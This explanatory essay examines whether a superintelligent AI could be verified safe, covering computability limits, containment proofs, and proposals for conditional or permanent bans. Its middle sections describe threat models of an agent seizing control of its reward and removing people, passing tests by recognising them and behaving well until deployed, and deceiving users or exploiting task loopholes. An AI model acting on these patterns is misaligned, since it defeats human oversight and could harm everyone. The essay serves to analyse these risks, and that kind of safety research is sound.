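# Permanent and temporary limits on verifying that a superintelligent AI is safe

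## What could stop us from showing that a superintelligent AI is safe?

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. People who study the prospect disagree about whether anyone could show that such a system would be safe before it runs. Some think nobody ever could, and a number of them conclude that nobody should build one. Others think the difficulty exists because the science is young, and that research could remove it. Both groups use the word "impossible", but not always in the same sense, so much of the dispute is about what exactly cannot be done and under which assumptions.

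### What there is to show

Verification means showing, before anyone relies on a system, that it has a stated safety property. The evidence may be a mathematical proof, an inspection of the system's internals, tests, or a mixture of these. Verification always needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, so that there is something to check the system against.

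*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines safety in terms of the possible states of the world. Let S be the set of all these states, and let G be the part of S that people would accept. People are safe from an AI if the state of the world stays inside G at every moment after somebody switches the AI on. Writing a specification means defining which states belong to G.

Nobody has specified exactly what a superintelligence must do to count as safe. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects more than thirty published definitions of the problem of controlling advanced AI. One requires only that AIs "will not do nasty things", while another requires that systems of any intelligence remain strictly under human control. Even a simple order can be specified in several ways. In Yampolskiy's example, a passenger tells a self-driving car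 to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it would apply some common sense first. Under aligned control, it would work out what the passenger intended, and under delegated control, it would decide for itself what is best for the passenger in the long run. A verifier could confirm that the car obeys every stop command literally, but the passenger could still die in a crash because the car stopped on a highway.

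Four descriptions of a system are easy to run together here:

- A system may simply be **safe**: it will in fact never take the world out of G, whether or not anybody knows this.
- A system **proved safe** comes with a deduction that starts from a model of the system and its surroundings and ends at the specification. The deduction is worth as much as the model and the specification are. A proof about source code does not cover a faulty chip.
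- A system **tested without failure** has behaved well on the inputs that somebody tried.
- People may **believe with high confidence** that a system is safe. This is a fact about the people, and their confidence may rest on proofs, on tests, or on nothing better than the developer's word.

For a very simple program the differences hardly matter. Yampolskiy grants that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe from its source code, and since the game has only a few thousand positions, a tester could also try them all. In larger systems the four can differ. A safe system may have no proof of safety, and a system that has passed every test may still fail. So it matters which of the four an impossibility argument applies to. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits of deduction rule out guarantees of 100%. That conclusion doesn't rule out showing safety with high confidence,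 unless one also accepts Yampolskiy's view that partial safety does not count as safety at all when human existence is at stake.

### Where a limit could come from

Some limits come from logic and computability. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute, and Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. Brcic and Yampolskiy trace two claims back to this theorem, that nobody can verify AI and that nobody can contain it. Research cannot remove in-principle limits like these while their assumptions hold.

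Other limits come from the amount of computation that verification takes. Suppose a verifier has to try every setting of 300 yes-or-no inputs. That makes 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking them all would eventually give the answer, but nobody could wait that long. This barrier is permanent only if there is no shortcut. Computer scientists strongly suspect that the hardest cases of many problems have none, but they have not proved it, and the system being verified may not be one of the hardest cases.

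Missing information could also stop us. As Brcic and Yampolskiy note, if several different inner structures would all produce the same observations, no amount of such data can identify the right one. They cite a result about inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour. Behaviour depends on both preferences and a way of planning, and even always choosing the simplest explanation does not separate the two. For example, somebody who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. For an observer who has only the moves, this limit is as firm as any theorem. It may disappear for an observer who can look inside the player or who has one well-founded assumption about the player's motives. Information can also be missing for practical reasons, such as a company keeping outsiders away from its models, which a law could change.

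The last source is the present state of science: nobody has yet found a way to verify that a superintelligent AI is safe. This limit is entirely contingent. It has no place in Brcic and Yampolskiy's classification, which sorts theorems by mechanism, because it isn't a theorem. Their category of deduction matches the limits of logic, and intractability matches the limits of computing resources. Indistinguishability and induction both concern missing information. Their remaining category, tradeoffs, covers results such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting method can have every property people want from one. Tradeoffs restrict which requirements a specification can consistently combine, which is a different problem from being unable to check whether a system meets them.

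Limits that come from logic hold in principle, while those that come from immature science could be overcome as the science develops. Limits that come from computing demands or missing information can be of either kind. We can't tell which until we specify how much computing power is available, which shortcuts are allowed, and how much access we have to the system's internals.

### Two meanings of "impossible"

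In *On Doing the Impossible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) looked back on AI problems that he had once written off as impossible and later came to see as merely very hard. He concluded that people use "impossible" to mean either a "mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" or "I can't see any way to do that", and admitted that he had always meant the second.

His example of the strict sense (as reprinted on Read the Sequences) is a perpetual motion machine made of gears. People understand gears well enough to prove that no collection of them will run forever. When people are confused about a field, failing to find a route to a solution tells them little about how much work will remain once the confusion clears. In a companion essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky lists proving an AI correct among the things his younger self called impossible, and says that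 such a problem may look less impossible after a year or five of study. It may also still look just as impossible after that time. Yampolskiy quotes both senses and says he aims to show that controlling AI is impossible in the strict sense.

Trisecting an angle is an impossibility that held. Greek geometers wanted a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. The proof that there is none came only in the nineteenth century, as Wikipedia (2022) records, some two thousand years later. In outline it is short. Every step with ruler and compass amounts to solving a linear or a quadratic equation. A length that such steps produce from a unit length therefore always has a degree that is a power of two, where the degree is that of the simplest equation with rational coefficients that the length satisfies. To trisect an angle of 60° is to construct the number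 x = cos 20°. The identity cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, with θ = 20°, gives

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

This cubic does not factor over the rational numbers, so x has degree three. Three is not a power of two, so no amount of patience or ingenuity will construct x with a compass and an unmarked ruler. If the ruler has two marks on it, a method credited to Archimedes can trisect any angle.

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people might work out the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars but would never, by any means, learn their chemical composition. *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) describes how the study of light from the Sun and stars proved him wrong. Sunlight spread through a prism shows dark lines at particular wavelengths. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff noticed that one pair matched bright lines that sodium produces in the laboratory, and he inferred that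 the Sun contains sodium. Within a few years, iron, calcium, magnesium, nickel and chromium had been found there too. By 1864 two English observers, William Huggins and William Miller, had described the spectra of about fifty stars and were matching their lines to elements.

Comte's claim was about missing information, and he was wrong about what information was available. In the passage that AIP's *Comte's Bad Prediction* reproduces, he held that every inquiry into the stars must in the end reduce to simple visual observation. But the starlight that reached his eye already carried information about the stars' chemistry. Joseph Fraunhofer had studied the lines in sunlight and starlight in 1814 and 1823, and Hearnshaw thinks Comte had evidently not read him. Comte was refuted in stages. The early results told astronomers which elements were present but not how much of each. Measuring the amounts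 took until about a century after his prediction because it needed atomic theory, a theory of ionisation and better instruments, most of which nobody in 1835 could have known would be needed.

### Impossible for which programs, and by which methods?

Even a proved impossibility may be narrower than it sounds. Let V(m, p) mean that method m reaches a correct and justified verdict on whether program p is safe. Three claims then look alike in ordinary English:

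- **No method works for every program.** For each m there is some p for which V(m, p) fails.
- **No method works for this program.** For one given p, V(m, p) fails for every m.
- **No program can be built for which a method works.** V(m, p) fails for every m and for every p that anyone could build, or, in the debate about superintelligence, for every superintelligent p.

The last claim is the strongest, because it entails the other two and neither of them entails it. Trisecting angles illustrates the difference. No ruler-and-compass construction trisects every angle, and none trisects a 60° angle. But a right angle can be trisected, since a 30° angle is easy to construct, so someone who is free to choose the angle can choose a right angle. An AI developer is in a similar position, at least in principle, because the developer chooses which program to build. A theorem of the weakest form leaves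 open whether some superintelligent program, perhaps one designed for the purpose, can be verified.

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky objects that people who call safe AI impossible in theory are generalising over every possible design of a mind, so a single counterexample would refute them. Yampolskiy in effect replies by looking at the hardest case. He sets aside the other variants of the control problem and concentrates on a superintelligence that keeps rewriting and improving itself, arguing that whoever can solve that can solve the easier ones. This reasoning works for solutions, but a proof that the hardest case is impossible would not cover the easier ones. Even if a self-rewriting superintelligence cannot be controlled, one with fixed code might be, and Yampolskiy leaves the easier variants to future work.

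An impossibility claim should define the range of methods it covers as carefully as the range of programs. Mario Brcic's *Impossibility theorems in AI* quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who argues that a proof that no method of type X solves a problem should lead people to look at methods outside X. He worries that such proofs "often are not very careful about X". Comte's claim about "any means" lacked this care, whereas the trisection proof states exactly which tools it allows.

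### Unsolved or unsolvable

In *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?* (Remmelt, 2023), Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI safety, asks whether controlling a superintelligent AI is impossible or a problem that nobody has solved yet. Control is a broader problem than verification, but if no superintelligent AI could be safe, a sound verifier, meaning one that never approves an unsafe system, could never approve a superintelligent one.

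Ellen thinks history supports neither answer. Engineers built flying machines and steered a rocket to the Moon after both had seemed out of reach. But able people also spent decades or longer on perpetual motion, and on a set of axioms for mathematics that would be consistent, complete and decidable, until physical laws or proofs showed that these were impossible. Their confidence was not evidence that the problems could be solved. David Hilbert was still declaring that mathematicians would know the answers when Gödel already had his first incompleteness theorem. Two decades of work on controlling AI have produced no solution, which is what we would expect whether the problem is very hard or impossible.

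*The Control Problem* proposes three steps to settle this: define "control", "general AI" and "to stay safe" so that each corresponds to something observable; state the laws that such a physical system must obey; and derive whether controlling the system contradicts its staying safe. Ellen expects a contradiction. He argues that machinery able to maintain and reproduce itself would gradually remake its surroundings to suit hardware, which tolerates temperatures and pressures that kill people, and that no built-in control could catch enough of the side effects to prevent this. But the essay omits the formal derivation, and one reader commented that the promised logical necessity was missing, since the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. The objection seems fair. The tendency Ellen describes might well be real, but he doesn't prove that it makes safe control impossible.

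Yampolskiy's case has a similar gap. He says that the control problem has no solution, but a page later he writes that nobody knows its status "with any degree of confidence". In their earlier survey, he and Brcic say that his proof holds under degenerate conditions, in which a command refers to itself as in the liar paradox. They also say that it covers only explicit control, in which an AI follows commands literally, such as by stopping a car on the highway when told to stop. They add that the same proof would apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to an agent's attempt to control itself. They take this odd result as a sign that the notion of control needs more work.

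## What is the argument for prohibition, and how much certainty does it demand?

Even a proof that nobody can verify a superintelligence would not tell anyone what to do about it. To reach a ban, the argument also needs a claim about what is at stake and a rule for acting when nobody can show that a system is safe. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. An unsafe superintelligence could do catastrophic harm that nobody could reverse.
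2. Nobody can currently show, before a superintelligence runs, that it is safe to a given standard.
3. Nobody should build a system that could do such harm until somebody can show that it is safe to that standard.
4. The verification gap, which is the distance between what people would have to show about a system's safety and what existing methods can show, will not close (a) ever, or (b) in time.

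The first three premises are enough to conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence today, and premise 4 determines how long that conclusion holds. Let B be the year somebody could first build a superintelligence if no law prevented it, and V the year people will first be able to verify that one is safe. If V comes before B, a prohibition never stops anyone. If V comes after B, the prohibition stops people from B until V and should then end. If V never comes, the prohibition should be permanent. Premise 4 therefore supports a permanent ban if it is worded with "ever" and a conditional ban if it is worded with "in time". The conditional ban needs much less support, because a forecast that builders are moving faster than verifiers is enough to justify it.

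Premise 1 rests largely on expert judgement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. These numbers are opinions, with no past cases to check them against, but premise 1 is only that the harm could happen. The harm Scher and colleagues consider irreversible is AI systems permanently taking power away from people. They separate it from other dangers of AI, such as wars, engineered pandemics and mass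 unemployment, which they think humanity would probably survive.

### Bans that somebody could lift

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will go ahead "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The drafters presumably thought these conditions could be met, since it would be odd to include them otherwise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

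The wording doesn't commit anyone to the view that the gap will close, though, and the signatories seem to disagree about whether it will. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control, which is premise 4 in its permanent form. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio spoke of what scientists must work out to advance towards superintelligence safely. Both could sign the same sentence because it leaves V open. Neither of its conditions is the same as verification, since scientists could agree and be wrong, and a superintelligence that everyone knew to be safe would remain prohibited if the public didn't want it.

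*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article whose co-authors include Bengio and Russell, proposes a ban on long-term planning agents, which are algorithms that make plans and prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. The article's main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to choose the actions that bring the most reward, a numerical score. If people might withhold the reward, a sufficiently capable agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process.

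Michael Cohen explained the reasoning in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. An agent that controlled its own reward would set it to the maximum. After that, it could do better only by lowering the chance that anyone ever interrupts the arrangement. This chance never reaches zero, and using more energy and resources can always lower it further, so the agent never has a reason to leave people enough to live on. The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, that it does not rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would be worthwhile, and that a takeover is possible for it. Cohen makes this claim about agents that satisfy these assumptions, and he does not say that developers will build them.

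The article's case for premise 2 is a dilemma about testing whether an agent would escape human control if it could. A tester who gives the agent a real opportunity to escape may lose control of it. A tester who gives it a fake opportunity learns something only if the agent believes it is real, because an agent that recognises the test has good reason to behave well until it is deployed. Cohen adds that fake opportunities might work for years, in hundreds of published experiments, and then fail on the first agent able to recognise them. Whether tests could still reveal something is an empirical question for later. The dilemma applies only to evidence from behaviour, not to inspection of an agent's internals or proofs about its design.

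Cohen has proposed a design that tries to avoid the problem. An agent works with one person inside a sealed room and values only the reward it receives during the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect that episode's reward. He thinks people could build this, though it would be less convenient. He also grants that harmless long-term planning agents exist in theory, but says nobody yet knows how to make them. He thinks legislators should relax the rules "with better theory and science". His ban therefore depends on the "in time" version of premise 4.

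Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, have drafted the most detailed version of a conditional ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, "potentially decades" from now. The draft limits the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Most of what the draft calls verification is checking that countries obey these limits, rather than checking that an AI is safe.

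Scher and colleagues support "in time" by arguing that AI developers are failing at problems that look much easier. People can still phrase requests so that models produce what their developers tried to prevent, and models still deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite efforts to stop them. This is reasonable evidence about the present rate of progress, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone could succeed after several decades of work. The case for the draft doesn't depend on the answer, because the draft only postpones development. The draft also stops development before AI can automate AI research, because they fear that such systems could produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. That would leave very little time between B and any attempt to respond.

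### Safety that has to last for ever

Roman Yampolskiy's version of the argument rests on a permanent limit. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the interviewer asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. He replied that controlling superintelligence is like building a "perpetual safety machine", and that this is impossible, just as a perpetual motion machine is. The forum post *Designing for perpetual control* opens with a 2024 remark in which he explains the comparison. Ordinary software stays the same until somebody changes it, but a superintelligence would keep learning and rewriting its own code, so somebody would have to guarantee that every new version was as safe as the last.

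Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, published a reconstruction of this argument. They used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions that guests expressed on the podcast, including premises that the speaker left unstated. Yampolskiy's conclusion, that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, comes out resting on eight:

- Perpetual motion is physically impossible.
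- Permanent control of a superintelligence is analogous to it.
- AI systems will keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet malicious people.
- With existential risks there is no second chance.
- Guaranteeing permanent safety amounts to writing the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more.
- Nobody has ever done this with any complex software. (Yampolskiy left this one unstated.)
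- Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it.
- A self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, which defeats guarantees about its properties.

The analogy with perpetual motion illustrates the conclusion but doesn't support it, because thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion and nothing on the list is a comparable law about safety. The premise about bugs sets a stricter standard than safety requires. Most bugs never kill anyone, and a system could contain thousands of them while the world stays within the states that people would accept. Nobody has yet kept complex software free of bugs, but that doesn't show it is impossible. The premise about code stored elsewhere assumes that the system can write to places nobody checks, which depends on how people build and confine it. The remaining claim, that verification never reaches certainty, may well be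 right, but it supports premise 2 only if the standard is certainty.

Koçak and colleagues also compare Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and he expects many well-behaved AI systems to make failures recoverable. He therefore rejects the fourth premise and the irreversibility in the first, but he does not dispute that dangerous systems should be safe. The wider debate looks similar. Across some 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, about 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. Language models did the sorting, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, although two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments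 without reservation.

It is harder to say which kind of ban Anthony Aguirre's argument supports. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded and directs the Future of Life Institute. In *Control Inversion*, he says that meaningful human control over an AI requires the ability to understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that such control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable, partly because controlling it would pit people against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls such AI "inherently uncontrollable" and still accepts that humanity may later choose to build it, once science and governance allow it to be done safely.

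These claims can be reconciled in two ways. Perhaps only the kind of AI that companies are now pursuing is uncontrollable, which is the kind *Keep the Future Human* makes its claim about. Or perhaps a superintelligence could be safe without being under anybody's control, and Aguirre does imagine future systems that are less like tools and more like wise benefactors. The second reading is a problem for the Statement that his institute published, because its signatories ask for superintelligence that is both safe and controllable. If no possible superintelligence can be controlled in his sense, nobody can ever meet that condition, and a ban that looks conditional is permanent.

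### Großmann's objection to "until"

All the conditional bans assume that in some year V people will be able to say the problem is solved. Großmann (2026) rejects this assumption in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He quotes MIRI's demand to stop AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem (how to make AI act as people intend), and objects that this demand treats safety as something people can settle once and for all.

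He gives several reasons. What people want from AI changes over time, partly because AI changes them. Whether an action is harmless can depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In one of his examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds, and a pathogen that relies on a closely related mechanism appears only later. Systems that are each safe alone may cause harm together. Rare failures also become likely with enough use. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a million independent uses have a 63% chance of at least one failure. He concludes that safety requires continual monitoring and adjustment, and that waiting for a solution delays measures that people need now.

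Großmann argues persuasively that no certificate should be valid forever. V therefore shouldn't stand for a single date, and a sensible condition for lifting the prohibition would include continued checks and a way to withdraw approval. But his alternative depends on people surviving the failures they learn from. Monitoring helps with two problems he discusses, a flood of automated paperwork and a biased policing system, because somebody can notice the harm and correct it. It doesn't help much with irreversible harm, the only kind premise 1 concerns. Someone who accepts premise 1 could agree with everything he writes about verification and become more inclined to support prohibition.

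### How safe would be safe enough?

The argument is valid only if premises 2 and 3 use the same standard. Suppose the standard is that the probability of catastrophe must be at most some number ε. If ε is zero, premise 2 is easy to defend, because nobody can be certain about any complex machine in the real world, but premise 3 is hard to defend. If ε is one in a thousand, premise 3 is plausible, but a theorem that rules out certainty doesn't establish premise 2. Many of the in-principle claims about AI rule out only certainty, while the argument for prohibition requires showing that we can't be confident enough to meet the standard.

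People who make the argument use different standards, often without noting the difference. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee. Bengio, in his comment on the Statement, wants AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is nearly as demanding. Cohen would allow agents once people "can be confident that they'll be safe". Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that industries such as nuclear power take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They don't name a tolerable risk, but the comparison suggests one below 0.1%, which is one-hundredth of 10%. Nautilus' *Building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette* places the burden of proof on companies, which leaves open how much evidence they need.

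One way to set ε is to work it out from the stakes. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a study of when countries would gain from a moratorium, give a safe win in the race to superintelligence a value of 1 and a catastrophe a cost of C. Their full model has two rival states. In a simpler case with no rival, let p be the probability of catastrophe. Building is then better than never building only if

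(1 − p) − pC > 0, which means p < 1/(1 + C).

Roussel and colleagues assign a 15% risk of catastrophe to racing. At that risk, building is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is less than about 5.7 times as bad as success is good. If it is a thousand times as bad, the risk has to be below 0.1%. The limit is stricter still if waiting would reduce the risk, because developers could then build later and the delay loses little. The case for a conditional ban is therefore strong at the risk levels that many experts report, and it does not depend on demanding certainty.

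The limit falls to zero only if C is infinite. Even if human extinction is infinitely bad, that doesn't justify demanding certainty, because a world without superintelligence also has some risk of extinction, from nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The best choice would then be whichever option makes extinction least likely, and that might in principle be a superintelligence with a small risk of its own. Prohibition has dangers too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI and open some routes to authoritarian rule.

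### Does a lasting risk make disaster certain?

Yampolskiy could reply that the risk never goes away, and that even a small risk becomes a certainty over a long enough time. Russell (2023) posed the problem in similar terms in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, asking the US Senate how people can keep power, "forever", over entities that will become more powerful than they are. If this reply works, the difference between certainty and adequate confidence disappears, because no lasting risk would be small enough to accept.

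The argument works if the risk stays the same. If H(T) is the sum of the yearly risks up to year T, the chance of reaching year T without disaster is e^(−H(T)). For a constant risk of 1% a year, which is roughly Hubinger's 10% in a decade spread evenly, H(100) = 1 and the chance of surviving a century is about 37%. As T grows, H(T) grows without limit and the chance of survival approaches zero.

Now suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves smoothly every ten years. It never reaches zero, but over all time it adds up to only 0.01 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.144. The chance of surviving for ever is therefore e^(−0.144), or about 87%. (If the risk instead stayed constant within each decade and halved suddenly at the end, the chance would be 82%.) The total is finite only if the risk falls fast enough. If it drops to a half of its initial level after ten years, a third after twenty, a quarter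 after thirty and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly.

| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Survive 10 years | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Halves every ten years | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter, … | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0% |

So a lasting risk does not make disaster certain. But an 87% chance of survival still leaves a 13% chance of catastrophe, which is worse than the 10% that Scher and colleagues reject. To keep the total below 0.1% with the same rate of halving, the yearly risk would have to start at about one in 14,000. The calculation shows that a risk can be small enough, but it gives no reason to think that the actual risk is that small.

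Whether the risk would fall over time depends partly on where it comes from. If it is a constant 1% a year, surviving one year doesn't change the risk in the next. But some of the risk may be uncertainty about something already fixed, such as whether the system has a fatal flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it does, and that a flawed system causes disaster at a rate of 10% a year. The risk in the first year is still about 1%, but each year without disaster makes it more likely that the system has no flaw, and the chance of surviving for ever is 90%. The risk falls in this way only if the system stays the same. A superintelligence that rewrites itself may introduce a new flaw with each version, and this part of Yampolskiy's argument holds up best against the objection.

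The risk would keep falling as AI advances only if people verified each generation more reliably than the last, although each is presumably harder to check. The forum post *What is it to solve the alignment problem* suggests a less ambitious aim, which is to be confident in the systems people are about to build rather than in the most intelligent systems that physics allows. That makes each task easier, but the next generation would still have to be verified. The total risk also depends on the number of systems. If the risk from each one halves every decade while the number of independently built ones doubles, the yearly total stays at about 1%. Großmann lists other pressures that could raise the risk, such as AI systems that copy themselves and competition that favours performance over safety. Systems that people have already verified might help to check or restrain later ones, as LeCun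 hopes. People could also stop at a verified system, forbid it to modify itself and build nothing more capable. That would remove the risk from new generations, but it would also require a prohibition.

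## Does undecidability make AI safety unverifiable?

The best-known argument that nobody will ever be able to verify that a superintelligence is safe comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer program can answer. Some yes-or-no questions are undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers them correctly in all of their infinitely many cases. According to this argument, if "Is this AI safe?" is undecidable, verifiers will never catch up with builders, however long a prohibition lasts.

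### The halting problem

The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

Turing's proof that no program can answer the question for all programs and inputs takes only a few steps. Suppose somebody had such a program and called it H. It would take the text of any program and any input, always finish, and correctly answer "halts" or "runs for ever". Then we could use H to write another program, P:

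1. P receives the text of some program q.
2. P uses H to find out whether q halts when q receives its own text as input.
3. If H answers "halts", P goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", P stops.

When P is given its own text as input, it loops forever if H's output is "halts" and stops if H's output is "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts.

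*Computability and Physical Theories* (2018) stresses that undecidability rules out only a general algorithm for settling every case. People can still settle particular cases, but "new and ever more clever solutions will always be required".

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalized the undecidability of halting. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, as long as the property meets two conditions. The property must depend only on what a program computes, meaning which output (if any) it gives for each input, and not on how the program is written. It must also be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and some don't.

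We can prove this by turning any question about halting into a question about the property. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Some other program, g, has it. To find out whether a program q halts on an input x, we write a new program that first runs q on x and then, if q halts, runs g on the user's input. If q halts, the new program computes exactly what g computes, so it has the property. If q never halts, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could determine whether any given program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

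"Never gives a harmful output" meets both conditions if we can define which outputs are harmful. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting.

In the theorem, a property is either trivial or non-trivial, with no degrees, though readers sometimes take "non-trivial" to mean "difficult". "Outputs 7 when given 3" is exactly as non-trivial as safety, and anyone can write a program that provably has that property. Von Wendt and Ellen overlook this when, in a summary of Yampolskiy's survey, they call safety "the most non-trivial property possible" and conclude that nobody can automatically test candidate AIs for it. The theorem rules out only an algorithm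 that works on every program.

### A program that does harm if another one halts

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It describes a superintelligent machine as a program R whose input D is the state of the world. Containing the machine requires two functions. Harm(R, D) determines whether running R on D would harm people, and Control(R, D) blocks R if it would. The paper shows that no program can compute Harm correctly for every R and D.

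The proof uses a Turing machine T, which is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and an input I for it. From these they build a program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for any explicit action that harms people and takes a finite time. T has no connection to the outside world, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I. If Harm worked for every program, we could apply it to HaltHarm to decide, for any T and I, whether T halts on I. Turing showed that this is impossible.

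This much is correct, but HaltHarm is not a superintelligence. To extend the result from arbitrary programs to superintelligent ones, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any Turing machine, that the state of the world includes every input such a machine could receive, and that the superintelligence's programming language contains HarmHumans(). They conclude that containing a superintelligence is incomputable. Haider takes the same step in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, arguing that a superintelligence's behaviour is at least as complex as any Turing machine's, so whether it will do harm is undecidable. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which also argues that powerful AI cannot be contained, is more careful and grants that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

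The added assumption does establish something about a single program. Suppose R reads a description of T and I from its input, simulates T on I, and does harm if the simulation ends. No algorithm can sort all of R's possible inputs into harmful and harmless ones. But this is because somebody programmed R to call HarmHumans() when the simulation ends. A program that could also simulate every Turing machine, but only printed the results, would be harmless on every input as long as printing is harmless. So the ability to run any computation doesn't make a system's safety undecidable. The system's harmful actions must also depend on the outcome of arbitrary computations, and Alfonseca and colleagues give no reason why this would have to be true of every superintelligence.

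They also allow for approximate methods. In the best case, they write, we would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. An error rate that small would satisfy any standard of safety short of certainty, at least on average. It would be less reassuring about one particular superintelligence, which might be among the few programs the method misjudges.

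### The reply from Cambridge

Newspapers reported the article as a proof that complex AI can never be safe. On 25 February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the theorem but objects that engineers need to verify only the particular programs they intend to use. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that people could design an AI not to execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary.

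Two short programs show how much depends on the particular case. The first is CSER's own example:

```
Program A:
    print "I am not dangerous"
    stop
```

Anyone who can read it can see that it is safe, and no theorem about programs in general makes this less certain. The other is almost as short:

```
Program B:
    n = 4
    repeat for ever:
        if no two prime numbers add up to n:
            HarmHumans()
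        n = n + 2
```

Program B checks each even number greater than 2 in order and does harm only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It starts with 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5, and does nothing harmful. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, states that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, program B is safe, but nobody can yet prove it. Testing could show that program B is unsafe but never that it is safe, because there would always be larger numbers left to try.

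Even so, program B's safety may be only temporarily unknown, since somebody might prove the conjecture. A developer also doesn't have to wait for a proof. If the loop ended at one million, an ordinary laptop could check every case in seconds. Deleting the line that calls HarmHumans() would make the program safe whether or not the conjecture is true, and in a program this small the developer can see which line to delete.

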